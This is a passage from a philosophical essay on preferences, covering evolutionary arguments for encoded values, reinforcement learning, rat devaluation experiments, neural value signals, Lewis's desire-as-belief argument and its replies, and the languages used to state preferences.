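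In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett accepts that some systems have no use for encoded values, so he limits his claim to body parts with alternative uses. A sensor in a car can trigger the airbag directly because the airbag does nothing else. Spurrett imagines a creature built like a Swiss Army knife, with separate appendages for drinking, eating and scratching its head. It would rarely have to choose between uses of the same part, but it would be huge and would carry a lot of equipment it hardly ever used. A dog, by contrast, has to choose between walking and scratching because it uses the same legs for both.

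The qualified version also excludes transparent environments, where simple cues reliably indicate what to do. It predicts encoded values only where their benefits outweigh their drawbacks and the design can evolve in small steps. These last two conditions protect the claim from obvious counterexamples but also make it hard to test, because nobody has a general measure of the drawbacks. Spurrett also acknowledges that a body with multi-purpose limbs could settle conflicts between uses with ranked reflexes or a lookup table. Whether encoded values would work better than those alternatives depends on what each would have to store and how good the resulting choices would be.

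### A table and a sum

The philosopher Armin Schulz compared encoded goals with stored responses, first in *The benefits of rule following* (2013) and later in a book, which he summarises in *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*. A creature that runs on reflexes needs a connection from each situation to a response. A creature that represents its goals can instead compute a response when it needs one, but this is slower and takes more attention. Schulz therefore expects representing goals to be an advantage only if the right response doesn't depend on just a few perceptual states, the creature can compute it fairly easily, and the environment changes fairly often. His example is an ape deciding which coalition to join. Offers come in many forms and the group's membership keeps changing, but the ape can often decide by attending to a few things, such as the coalition's size and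 its own rank.

Suppose an animal has five needs (food, water, warmth, rest and safety), and each can be absent, mild, strong or urgent. The animal then has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible internal states. A table listing a response to each state would have 1,024 entries, and more if the responses also depended on the animal's surroundings.

Suppose the animal can take six actions, and it stores how much each action contributes to each need. These returns take 6 × 5 = 30 numbers. It also stores how much each level of each need matters, and these weights take another 5 × 4 = 20 numbers. The animal therefore stores 50 numbers instead of 1,024 entries. To value an action, it multiplies the action's return for each need by the weight for that need's current level, then adds the five results.

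Suppose the animal is urgently thirsty and mildly hungry, so water has a weight of 9, food has a weight of 2, and its other needs have a weight of 0. Drinking at the stream has a return of 3 for water, so its value is 9 × 3 = 27. Eating fruit has returns of 2 for water and 3 for food, so its value is 9 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 24. The animal goes to the stream. If it gets hungrier and the weight of food rises to 4, the value of eating fruit rises to 30 and the animal does that instead. If a dry summer shrivels the fruit, the animal has to change one number, the return of fruit for water, whereas with the table it would have to reconsider every entry that names fruit. A sixth need would enlarge the table to 4,096 entries but add only ten numbers to the existing fifty.

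The saving in storage depends on the assumption that returns can be added. Dry seeds may be worth much less to an animal that is already parched, in which case a single return for seeds isn't enough. If every combination of needs had its own effect on every action, the animal would have to store 6 × 1,024 = 6,144 values, six times as many as the table holds. Shizgal and Conover's results in rats suggest that two rewards can combine roughly additively, although sugar and brain stimulation are a small sample of what a rat cares about. Schulz's condition that the response be easy to compute also matters here, because the sum takes 30 multiplications and 24 additions for each decision, while the table takes one lookup.

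Reviewing Schulz's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zoe Drayson objected that the resources needed for reflexes and for computing are not comparable. One of Schulz's examples reduces 16 behavioural dispositions to eight, as though the creature had to store and consider each one. But a reflex is a physical connection, so a creature with 16 of them doesn't search through a list. Building and maintaining the connections takes energy, while computing takes time and attention, and Drayson finds no common measure for the two in the book. The comparison of 1,024 with 50 has the same weakness. It counts what a designer would have to specify, which matters for how easily evolution or learning could adjust the creature, but it doesn't measure the resources a brain uses.

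The animal could also rank its five needs, attach one action to each, and act on the highest-ranking need that is at least strong. This design takes hardly any storage, less than either of the others. Schulz's argument gives such an animal little reason to switch to encoded values, since it has no large table to replace. If encoded values are better than Sterelny's hierarchy, it must be because they lead to better choices.

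### What a strict priority gives up

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an animal choosing between two places to feed always puts safety first. The near patch offers a meal of 50 kilojoules and a 100-in-a-million risk of being killed. The far patch offers 500 kilojoules and a risk of 101 in a million. The animal chooses the near patch because it is safer, without comparing the meals. It gives up nine-tenths of the food it could have had to avoid one extra chance in a million of being killed.

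An animal that traded food off against the risk of death could count each kilojoule as one point and death as a loss of 100,000 points. The near patch is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 points and the far patch 500 − 10.1 = 489.9. For the near patch to be the better choice, death would have to count as a loss of more than 450 million points, equal to 900,000 of the larger meals. A strict priority on avoiding death would reject the far patch however large the meal became. Spurrett says that such hierarchies "leave money on the table".

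A defender of the hierarchy can fairly answer that no real animal detects a difference in risk of one in a million. If the animal treats every risk below some threshold as safe, both patches count as safe and the animal chooses the one with more food. But this repair fails for two patches whose risks lie just either side of the threshold. A fixed threshold also fits badly with animal behavior, because very hungry animals often accept foraging risks that well-fed ones avoid. The hierarchy can match this if its threshold rises with hunger. The threshold then sets how much danger the animal will accept for food at each level of hunger, so the supposedly strict ranking begins to work like an exchange rate between safety and food.

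Sterelny didn't say how rigid his hierarchy was. Spurrett read "fixed" as a strict priority, so the example counts only against strict hierarchies. Animals do seem to simplify their choices by switching between broad modes, such as foraging and defending a territory. Spurrett accepts this but points out that they still have to choose within a mode. Herring gulls, for instance, prefer to brood some eggs over others, according to size, shape, colour and position. Spurrett expects real animals to use a mix of methods, perhaps making fine comparisons among foods but relying on a crude trigger for flight. Some behaviour, such as a newborn's first movements to get food, may involve no comparison at all, because doing anything else would nearly always be worse.

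### Does a learned policy contain preferences?

Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, studies how a system can learn what to do from rewards. The system follows a *policy*, which relates situations to actions. In temporal-difference learning, the system compares the reward it receives with the reward it expected and uses the difference to improve the policy. Some systems learn a nearly optimal policy this way without a model of how one situation leads to another. Spurrett takes this as evidence that preferences could have evolved before beliefs. He thinks even these simple learners have preferences, because a policy ranks the available actions and a measure of reward drives the learning.

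However, a policy need not rank anything. Suppose it is the table from the example, with one action for each of the 1,024 states. Where the entry is "eat fruit", the table doesn't specify whether drinking comes second or last. Any preferences an observer finds in such a policy are implicit, as with the table of drinks in the first section.

Other policies attach a probability to each action, perhaps 70 per cent for fruit, 20 for drinking and 10 for sleep. These probabilities rank the actions only by how likely the agent is to take them. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that keeps a number for each action, raises it when the action earns more than the average reward and lowers it when the action earns less. Sutton and Barto call these numbers preferences but warn that they don't represent amounts of reward. Adding 1,000 to all of them would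 not change the system's behaviour. The numbers reflect how well actions have done, so they are close to encoded values, but they don't include a value for the fruit itself.

Spurrett's point about learning is stronger. A system can't compare the reward it received with the reward it expected unless something in it represents the expected reward. But the system may not need that estimate to choose. In a common design, one component, the actor, holds the policy and another, the critic, estimates reward. If an engineer removed the critic after training, the actor would keep making the same choices but would stop improving. Evolution could similarly tune a policy over many generations in creatures that can't learn. Spurrett considers that case and calls the resulting policy "close enough to having preferences".

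It may be close enough for his purpose, which is to explain how a creature sets priorities among its actions. The difference matters when the value of an outcome changes. An agent that computes with returns can lower its value for fruit as soon as it learns that the fruit makes it ill. An agent with only a policy has learned what to do in each state but has no separate value for fruit, so it has to change its responses one at a time. Psychologists have tested animals for this difference.

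### Rats that have gone off their food

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. They then took the lever away, let the rats eat one of the foods, and injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, until the rats avoided that food. Finally they returned the lever but delivered no pellets, so the rats couldn't learn anything new about which food pressing produced. Rats that had learned to avoid the food they used to work for pressed less than rats that had learned to avoid the free food.

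This is hard to explain if the rats had learned only to press when they saw the lever. Both groups had earned food by pressing, and both had been ill, so neither their training nor the illness accounts for the difference. The rats that pressed less must have connected pressing with a particular food and used that food's new value. This fits Papineau's distinction between stimulus-response learning, in which an animal connects a cue with an action, and response-outcome learning, in which it also registers what the action brings.

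Sterelny responded to Dickinson's experiments by proposing that rats have a fairly fine-grained set of drives and that their learned responses depend on which drives are active. Papineau agrees that this explains the data without attributing high-level reasoning to rats. But general hunger can't explain the results, because the rats were still hungry. They would need something like a separate drive for each familiar food. Such a drive would reflect how much a rat wants that food, change when the food has made it ill, and affect both eating and lever-pressing, which makes it hard to distinguish from an encoded value. It would also meet two of the tests for an explicit preference, because more than one process uses it and it can change without retraining the rest. The experiment doesn't show what in the rat's brain carries it.

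Adams found in 1982 that rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less once the food had made them ill. Rats that had made 500 kept pressing about as much as rats whose food was still good, even though they too had learned to avoid eating the pellets. So an animal can have an up-to-date value for a food and act without using it. This roughly fits Schulz's condition about change, since after 500 identical rewards the rat has had no sign that its situation will change, and a ready-made response is quicker.

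The rats that kept pressing may have been following a policy that stores no values. They may equally have stored a value for pressing, built up over hundreds of pellets, that would fall only after pressing had led to a disappointing outcome a few times. We can learn from the experiment whether an animal uses the current value of an outcome, but if it doesn't, we can't tell whether it uses any values at all, because either explanation would keep it pressing.

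### Looking for values in the brain

Neuroscientists have looked for these values in the brain. According to *Representations of Value in the Brain*, if animals compare options on a single scale, and neurons do the comparing, then one would expect to find an abstract representation of value somewhere in the nervous system. In 1999, Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher recorded from neurons in an area of monkeys' parietal cortex that is active before eye movements. The monkeys earned juice by looking at one of two targets, and the experimenters varied the expected amount of juice from each movement. The neurons fired more before a movement when its expected return was higher. In 2008, Klein, Deaner and Platt found that neurons of this kind also reflected the value of social rewards.

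Eye movements suit this research because six muscles control each eye and the eye can't turn up and down at once. The brain therefore already needs a place where conflicting movements compete. Spurrett argues that values could act at such places, without a central register that the brain has to consult for every decision.

For humans, the evidence comes mostly from brain imaging, which records activity across large groups of neurons. Dino Levy and Glimcher pooled thirteen imaging studies in 2012 and found that activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, rose with the value of several kinds of reward. According to Spurrett, these studies used money, consumer goods, food and drink, physical pain and social reputation. He reports similar findings for the ventral striatum, a region deeper in the brain. This is good evidence that one region responds to very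 different rewards, but weaker evidence for a common scale, because neighbouring groups of neurons could each respond to one kind of reward and still look like a single signal in a scanner.

Recordings from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, partly answer that worry. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes three groups of neurons in primates. One encodes the value of an individual offer, another the value of the option the animal chooses, and the third which good it has chosen. These neurons respond to an offer the same way whatever the alternative, which would help to keep choices transitive. Other neurons in the region respond to an odour that the animal associates with a particular juice. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* reports that this response weakens once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice, as one would expect if the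 neurons tracked the drink's current value.

Spurrett cites evidence that an animal that encodes values may still choose inconsistently when the menu changes. Nerve cells generally register differences from a shifting baseline, which makes better use of their limited range, and they may encode values the same way. If so, adding a poor option to the menu can shrink the represented difference between two good ones.

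In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that such recordings don't establish that brains encode values. They accept that the activity of many neurons rises and falls with an animal's subjective value for an option. But researchers estimate that value from the animal's choices, so anything else that goes along with choosing may correlate with it too. For example, a monkey that expects more juice probably pays more attention and prepares its movement more vigorously. Hayden and Niv propose that brains don't, by default, choose using values on a common scale, and that animals may instead learn policies directly. If they are right, many animals resemble an actor without a critic, and some of Spurrett's best evidence for encoded values reflects other processes.

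The rats of 1981 are hard for the simplest version of this proposal to explain, because they changed what they did at the lever before they had any new experience of pressing it. Someone who favours policies can reply that the rat's current appetite for each food is part of the state its policy responds to. This is close to Sterelny's reply about fine-grained drives and has the same drawback, because the appetite now plays much of the role that an encoded value would, even if it isn't a number on a scale that covers everything.

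We should learn more from interfering with the brain than from recording its activity, but here the results diverge. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports this finding in rats and notes that causal evidence for the region's role was sparse. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, add that animals do not need the orbitofrontal cortex when they have directly experienced the values in question. They suspect that it represents the structure of a task, which an animal can use to predict outcomes and their value.

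By contrast, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak electrical stimulation of the region disrupted monkeys' comparisons between juices without altering the values of the offers. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* also treats stimulation as having established that these neurons influence choice. These findings conflict less with the inactivation results than they seem to, because stimulation can show that a region contributes to a choice when it is working even if inactivation shows that the animal has another way to choose when it isn't. Evidence from Adams's rats suggests that a single animal can have both ways of choosing, since they consulted the value of their food after 100 rewards but apparently stopped after 500.

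## Whether a preference is a belief about what is good

A rat that gets ill after eating a food values that food less. This change may partly correct a mistake, because the rat may have wrongly expected the food to be safe. But the value also reflects how much the rat minds being ill, and it is less clear that minding something can be correct or incorrect. The same doubt applies to people's preferences. If preferring tea to coffee is believing that tea is better, then the preference can be true or false, and with good enough grounds it can count as knowledge. An agent would then have the same reasons to record its preferences explicitly as it has to record anything else it knows. If a preference isn't a belief, we need a separate argument for each of those reasons.

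### What an agent can do with knowledge

Suppose Nadia knows that the café on her street closes at six. She can store this fact and recall it when a friend suggests meeting there. She can infer from it that a meeting at seven will have to be somewhere else. If a new notice on the door gives a different closing time, she can correct what she has stored. She can also tell her friend when the café closes, so that her friend knows it too.

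Nadia can write down a preference, such as "tea before coffee", and look it up later in much the same way as a closing time. One difference is that asking for a preference sometimes creates one, whereas asking about a closing time doesn't change it.

We can also draw inferences from preferences, as we do from beliefs, provided the preferences have the right form. Brandom examines this condition in *What Do Expressions of Preference Express?* (2011). He imagines someone who reasons that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she ought not to prefer C to A. A preference can appear in the "if" part of such a sentence only if a declarative sentence can express it, and a bare tendency to reach for the teapot doesn't yet have that form. Nadia's inference about the café is good because its conclusion must be true if its premises are. If preferences are neither true nor false, we can't defend the step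 from "tea over coffee" and "coffee over water" to "tea over water" in that way, and we need another defence, such as the money-pump argument.

Correction is harder to extend to preferences. An agent can correct a preference because it clashes with others, as Carla could when her choices of drinks formed a circle. Brandom points out that an economist who defines preferences by choices can't describe her as mistaken. By that definition, her circular choices reveal no preferences among the drinks, and lacking a preference isn't irrational. To criticise her, we have to credit her with three conflicting preferences. An agent can also correct a preference after learning something about the options, for example that the coffee is decaffeinated.

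Neither correction requires any facts about what is good. But if Nadia's preferences are consistent and she is right about everything the drinks contain and do, she could still discover that tea isn't better than coffee only if there were a standard for assessing the preference itself as better or worse. Brandom distinguishes this kind of *standard* from a *measure* of preference such as utility, which measures how strongly an agent prefers something.

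Communication raises the same issue. When Nadia tells her friend about the café, the friend comes to share her belief. When she tells her host that tea is better than coffee, he learns what to pour for her, but he doesn't usually begin to prefer tea himself. If there were facts about which drink is better and Nadia were a good judge of them, her opinion should carry some weight with him. People do give weight to some opinions of this kind, as when a friend who has read two novels says which is better.

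### Seeing what one wants as good

Philosophers use the name *guise of the good* for the view that to want something is to see it as good in some way. Aquinas and Kant held versions of it, and Elizabeth Anscombe revived it in her book *Intention* (1957). As Bond (1981) explains in *On Desiring the Desirable*, she argued that we can understand someone's wanting a thing only if we know what he sees as desirable about it. If a man says he wants a saucer of mud, we ask what it is for. If he doesn't want to use it, look at it or enjoy it in any way, we wonder whether he means it. The mud need not be good, but he has to see it as good in one of the ways things can be good.

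Donald Davidson, who held that an intention is a judgement that an action is desirable, wrote that the thesis has "an air of self-evidence". According to *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, other philosophers, including Michael Stocker, are just as certain that it is false. In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman complains that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square", who does nothing intentionally unless he sees it or its consequences as desirable. People seem to want things they judge bad. Someone in a rage may want to smash a plate precisely because it would be destructive. Conversely, a person with depression may sincerely judge that seeing her friends would be good but have no wish to see them.

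A philosopher could accept that people want only what they see as good and still deny that they want whatever they see as good, or the reverse, but someone who thinks that a preference is a belief about the good needs both claims. The plate is a problem for the first claim, and depression is a problem for the second.

The smoker who reaches for a cigarette while judging it better not to is an easier case for the guise of the good, because he can still see the pleasure of smoking as good. But almost everything is good in some respect, so we learn little about what he prefers from knowing that he sees some good in smoking. He still judges that not smoking would be better.

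Sergio Tenenbaum suggests that a desire is an appearance of the good. A cigarette can look good to someone who judges it bad, just as a straight stick can look bent in water to someone who knows it is straight. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his book *Appearances of the Good* defends the view against the charge that it leaves no room for weakness of will, depression or perversity. The view fits the examples well. The plate looks worth smashing to the angry person, and the depressed person's friends no longer look worth seeing to her, whatever she believes about them. But an appearance isn't a belief, so on this view a preference could be evidence about what is good without being knowledge of it.

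Other defenders deny that examples could refute the thesis. According to the review of *Desire, Practical Reason, and the Good* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the thesis concerns what action and motivation are and isn't a psychological claim to test against cases. The reviewer adds that it seems more plausible if it covers only rational agents. A defender could then say that someone who smashes a plate while seeing nothing good in doing so is only lashing out, not fully acting. But restricting the thesis this way would exclude some preferences, including those of the rats at the lever, which adjusted their behaviour to the value of their food without, as far as anyone knows, forming judgements about the good.

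Alex Gregory compares the guise of the good with a "guise of reasons", the view that we want to do only what we believe we have reason to do. This view more easily explains why people want to do their duty even when they expect nothing good to come of it. But it still ties wanting to a belief, so it must also explain how a depressed person can believe she has every reason to go out and still not want to.

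### Direction of fit

Many philosophers think that beliefs and desires are too different for either to be a form of the other. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) retells a story of Anscombe's that they often use to explain the difference. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list says butter but he buys margarine, his mistake is in what he bought, and he can't fix it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" for the same purchase, the mistake is in the record, and he should correct it.

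A belief, like the detective's record, should change to fit the world, whereas someone with a desire tries to change the world to fit it, as a shopper does with the shopping list. Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*. Sobel and Copp, who reject it as a way to define belief and desire, present it as a modern version of David Hume's claim that a desire doesn't represent anything. The distinction is also consistent with the theory of desire that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most widely held. On that theory, someone who wants tea is disposed to get some, and any favourable thoughts about tea are side effects.

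Direction of fit doesn't rule out a state that is both a belief and a desire. Such a state would have to fit the world in both directions at once, but the belief and the desire concern different things. Nadia's desire is *for tea*, and her belief is *that tea would be good*. If she finds the teapot empty, she needn't give up either. One state could therefore be true or false depending on what is good and also move her to make tea, so an opponent needs a further argument.

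### Lewis's argument

In *Desire as belief* (1988), the philosopher David Lewis defends the Humean view that desires move us to act and beliefs only guide us towards what we desire. He imagines an opponent who describes a university department choosing between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend and a pleasant colleague. Meane is the opposite, but a slightly better philosopher. You vote for Meane because you believe it would be good if he got the job, and this belief seems to overcome all your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold. Your wish to hire the best candidate gives you no pleasure, but it is still a desire.

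Both sides can describe the vote in their own terms, so Lewis put the opposing view into a form he could test. Let V(A) be how much a rational agent desires that A be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let P be her probability for a claim. The view then says that for every A,

V(A) = P(A is good).

Lewis combined this with a second assumption, now usually called *invariance*, that V(A) doesn't change when the agent learns that A is true. The idea is that how good something would be doesn't depend on whether it has happened.

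Lewis had a more exact argument that learning A gives an agent no reason to change V(A), the value she assigns to A. V(A) is an average of the values of all the complete ways in which A could be true, weighted by their probabilities given A. Learning A leaves those weights unchanged. So V(A) can change only if the agent revises the value of some complete possibility, and Lewis thought she never has reason to, because a complete possibility already specifies what is good in it. His example is a possibility in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer forever. He says he must value it highly, since pain is good there by stipulation. His actual opinion of pain leads him to give the possibility a tiny probability, but not a lower value.

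Now suppose the agent learns A. Her desire for A must equal the probability that A is good, now that she knows A is true. By invariance, it must also equal her earlier desire. The two assumptions therefore require that

P(A is good, given A) = P(A is good).

Whether A is true must have no bearing on whether A is good. An agent's probabilities may meet this condition at first, but ordinary learning can change them so that they no longer do.

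Suppose Nadia's friend Omar has applied for a job abroad. She thinks there is a 1/2 probability that he will get it and a 1/2 probability that it would be good if he did, and she treats these as independent. Then someone who knows the answers tells her that at least one of the two claims is true. This rules out the case where both are false and leaves the other three equally likely.

| | Before the remark | After the remark |
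|---|---|---|
| Omar gets the job, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Omar gets the job, and that isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He doesn't get it, though it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He doesn't get it, and it wouldn't be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Probability that his getting it is good | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| The same probability, given that he gets it | 1/2 | 1/2 |

After the remark, Nadia's desire for Omar to get the job should have strength 2/3. If she then hears that he got it, the probability that this is good falls to 1/2, and her desire should fall with it. This change in her beliefs is sensible, because Omar's success is enough to make the remark true, so the remark no longer gives her any reason to think that his success is good. But if invariance holds, her desire can't fall.

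*Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017) sets out the argument with the same kind of remark. The gap can be much larger. If Nadia had started with a probability of 1/10 for each claim, the remark would have raised the probability that the job is good to about 0.53, while the probability that it is good given that Omar gets it would have stayed at 0.1. So the argument still applies if desires only *roughly* match beliefs about the good. Lewis concluded that we should keep the standard way of updating probabilities and reject the equation.

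### Replies to Lewis

The proof treats "A is good" as a single proposition whose probability changes. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) suggests that the sentence may instead express different propositions as the agent's state of mind changes, much as "I am hungry" does for different speakers. G. E. Moore described one such theory, in which calling something good says that the speaker approves of it. If the remark about Omar changes Nadia's attitudes, it can also change what she would mean by "it would be good for him to get the job", and the probability of the new proposition could still match her desire.

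Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it was too easy. There will nearly always be *some* proposition whose probability matches the strength of Nadia's desire, but that doesn't make it the proposition that the job is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that well-established theories give a principled basis for choosing the proposition. Many consequentialists, for example, say that the right act is the one with the best expected results by the agent's own estimate, so what "right" refers to already depends on the agent's probabilities.

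The suggestion also makes disagreement harder to explain. If Nadia says the job would be good and Bruno says it wouldn't, each reports their own attitude, and both may be correct. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who think they have similar minds can treat such a difference as a sign that someone lacks information or has reasoned badly, which gives Nadia and Bruno something to discuss. But the suggestion complicates even storage. If Nadia writes down "the job would be good" on Monday, the sentence may express something else when she reads it on Friday, so she would also have to record the attitudes she had when she wrote it.

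Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the meaning of "good" fixed and look at what Nadia learned. The remark about Omar mixes an ordinary fact with a claim about value. They treat each possible world as a pair, with all the ordinary facts in one part and all the facts about value in the other. If an agent considers the two parts independent, learning ordinary facts never changes her beliefs that are purely about value. Her desires can then match those beliefs and also satisfy invariance, as long as she considers only propositions about ordinary facts, and whether those propositions are good depends only on the facts about value.

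Remarks like the one about Omar can connect the two parts, so they may not be independent. In that case Bradley and List would give up invariance. If the truth of A is evidence about whether A is good, then learning A *should* be able to change the desire for A. They also reject Lewis's claim that the value of a complete possibility is fixed. How fast someone runs and how high she jumps are ordinary facts, but how much each event counts towards being a good athlete is a question of value. An athlete who expects to sprint badly and jump well will prefer possibilities in which jumping counts for more. If she learns that she will sprint well, her preference may reverse.

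Lewis's opponent can therefore keep the equation by giving up either invariance or the connection between what is true and what is good. Giving up the connection is a problem if we want preferences to be knowledge. Nadia could learn by observation whether coffee keeps her awake, but not whether sleep matters more than taste. Bradley and List don't claim that facts and values can always be separated like this, but where they can, an agent's most basic preferences would be beliefs that ordinary evidence can't correct, and openness to correction was one of the main reasons for treating preferences as knowledge.

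Campbell objects to the table itself. He argues that if the equation is true, the probability that A is good must equal the probability that something good is the case, given A. That probability already assumes A, so learning A can't change it, and the mismatch never arises. He admits that Lewis could instead argue from an older and disputed theorem of his own, which says that no proposition's probability can systematically match a conditional probability in this way.

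A more basic problem is that the equation leaves out *how* good things are. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) describes a case in which two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, so by the equation your desire to save her is close to the maximum of 1. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, but a probability can't exceed 1. If you are 90 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good and 95 per cent sure that saving both would be, the equation makes saving both only about 5 per cent more desirable, though you would surely make more than 5 per cent extra effort to save Bob too.

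They reject invariance too. Lewis used a decision theory in which the value of a proposition measures how welcome the news of it would be. Someone who is almost certain that she will survive the day won't be excited to hear it, and the desirability of a good outcome falls towards neutral as she becomes certain of it. If that is right, Lewis's argument fails, although the simple equation is still false.

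Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person desires something in proportion to its *expected* goodness. Expected goodness is calculated like expected utility, but with degrees of goodness in place of utilities and with probabilities that assume the person gets what she desires. If saving one friend is certain to be worth one unit and saving both is certain to be worth two, saving both is twice as desirable. Bradley and Stefánsson accept a version of this in which the content of the claims about goodness shifts with the agent's attitudes, as Hájek and Pettit had suggested. Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents can both accept his formula, because they can still disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine what makes an outcome good, as Humeans hold. The formula connects preferences with expectations about the good, but it leaves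 open whether the preferences or the beliefs come first.

### Evaluations and relevant properties

A preference may respond to reasons without being a belief about facts independent of the agent. Daniel Hausman thinks a preference is a *total comparative evaluation*, meaning that it ranks options against one another by everything the agent considers relevant, including duties as well as pleasures. Because it is an evaluation, it is more like a judgement than a craving.

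In everyday speech, we would say that the voter in Lewis's story prefers Neiss but votes for Meane out of duty. Hausman would say that the voter prefers Meane, because the voter's comparison includes both his duty and his dislike of Meane. A friend can criticise the evaluation by pointing out that the voter overlooked something that mattered to him, or gave too much weight to one brilliant paper. This criticism appeals to what the voter himself considers relevant, so it makes sense whether or not there are independent facts about the good. Hausman's account has more trouble with the smoker. If the smoker's total evaluation favours not smoking, then either he is acting against his preference or the evaluation wasn't total.

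Hausman says what a preference takes into account, but not how an agent gets from those considerations to a ranking. Dietrich and List (2013) formalize this step in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*. In their theory, an agent's preferences depend on its *motivating reasons*, which are the properties of the options that matter to it at the time, and on a *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of these properties. Of two options, the agent prefers the one whose combination ranks higher.

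Suppose three properties of drinks can matter to Nadia.

| | Warm | Rich taste | Lets her sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | yes | no | yes |
| Coffee | yes | yes | no |
| Water | no | no | yes |

Her weighing relation ranks "warm and lets her sleep" highest among the combinations these drinks have. "Warm and rich" and "lets her sleep" alone are tied for second, followed by "warm" alone and then none of the properties. On a weeknight all three properties matter to her, so she prefers tea and is indifferent between coffee and water. On Saturday sleep stops mattering because she can lie in the next morning. Of the properties that still matter, coffee is warm and rich, tea is only warm, and water has none. She now prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, although her ranking of combinations hasn't changed.

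We can test some of the theory's consequences. Nadia should be indifferent between drinks with the same relevant properties, so on a weeknight she should like tea exactly as much as any other warm drink that lets her sleep and doesn't taste rich. If a new property starts to matter to her, her preference between two drinks that both lack it must stay the same. She can also rank drinks she has never compared. Decaffeinated coffee is warm and rich and lets her sleep, so if she ranks that combination highest, she should prefer it to tea on a weeknight. In standard decision theory, new beliefs can change an agent's preferences among uncertain prospects but not among fully described outcomes. Dietrich and List allow preferences among fully described outcomes to change too, when different reasons start to motivate the agent.

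The example also separates what Nadia can know from what may only be an attitude. It is an ordinary fact that coffee keeps her awake, which she can check and tell others. It is a fact about *her* that sleep matters to her tonight. Only the ranking of combinations remains in dispute, and Dietrich and List leave open whether it consists of judgements about which combinations are better or simply of dispositions to prefer some to others. Either way, when Nadia changes her mind about decaffeinated coffee, she is correcting a belief about the drink and can keep the same ranking.

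### If there are no facts about the good

Suppose nothing is better than anything else. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that people could still make and believe claims about value, even if every such claim were false. They also note a strange result if desires are beliefs about what is good. A rational agent who knew the truth would give a probability of 0 to anything's being good, and so would desire nothing. Nadia, for example, would have no answer for her host. But people who come to think that there are no facts about the good still order tea, which suggests that at least some of their preferences were never beliefs about what is good.

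Whether or not a preference is a belief about what is good, people can have knowledge about preferences. The claim "Nadia prefers tea to coffee" is true or false whatever we think about the good, and both she and her host can know it. They can store it, look it up, draw conclusions from it, correct it and tell other people. But knowing that she prefers tea is different from preferring it. Suppose a household robot has a record of its owner's tastes. The record describes someone else, like the detective's notes, so the robot should update it if the owner stops liking tea. It also guides what the robot tries to bring about, like the shopping list.

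Nadia's own note, "tea before coffee", could also either describe her tastes or guide her choices. If she meant it as a description and got her tastes wrong, she should correct it. If she has decided to choose by it, changing the note changes one of her preferences. In that case the note is no more a piece of knowledge than a shopping list is, but it still gives her something useful to consult, reason from and revise. She would have to justify the rules for reasoning from it by their effects on her choices, since she couldn't say that they lead from truths to truths.

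She also could no longer sensibly ask whether tea is better than coffee independently of her preferences. She could still ask whether she would keep preferring tea if she knew more about both drinks and had compared this preference with her others.

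## Languages for stating preferences

Nadia's note "tea before coffee" states one comparison, and a slightly longer note could cover every drink in her kitchen. Her preferences among whole dinners are harder to write down. If a dinner has ten yes-or-no features, such as whether to serve soup and whether to eat outdoors, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible dinners and 523,776 pairs to compare. Comparing one pair every ten seconds for eight hours a day would take her about six months. The same numbers apply to a ballot with ten yes-or-no questions when a voter's answer to one depends on the others.

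Nadia can't store that many comparisons one by one, so she has to state something shorter that implies them. In *Preference Handling*, Brafman and Domshlak distinguish an ordering of outcomes from the language used to describe it, and they add a rule of interpretation to connect the two. Without such a rule, "meat is better than fish" could mean that every dinner with meat is better than every dinner with fish, or only that meat is better when two dinners are otherwise the same.

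The language also affects how hard it is to work out which outcome is best, or which of two outcomes is better. In some languages, finding the best outcome is easy but comparing two others is very hard.

### Goals

A goal divides outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that don't. Early AI research relied on goals. Brafman and Domshlak think goals work for certain puzzles but are too crude in general, because people often don't know what is available. Suppose Nadia wants a flat with a balcony for under €900 a month. If there isn't one, her goal doesn't help her choose among the other flats. If there are forty, she may take the first she sees and miss a much better one.

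Adding more goals does little to distinguish between outcomes if the goals are absolute, meaning that any outcome that satisfies a goal is at least as good as any outcome that doesn't. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) consider such goals in *A Logic of Relative Desire*. Suppose Nadia wants a balcony and also wants a quiet street. The first goal makes a noisy flat with a balcony at least as good as a quiet flat without one. The second makes the quiet flat at least as good as the noisy one, so the two are equally good, whatever Nadia thinks of noise. Doyle and colleagues proved that any number of independent goals leaves at most three levels, for outcomes that satisfy all of the goals, some of them or none, so with ten goals, a flat that meets nine is no better than a flat that meets one.

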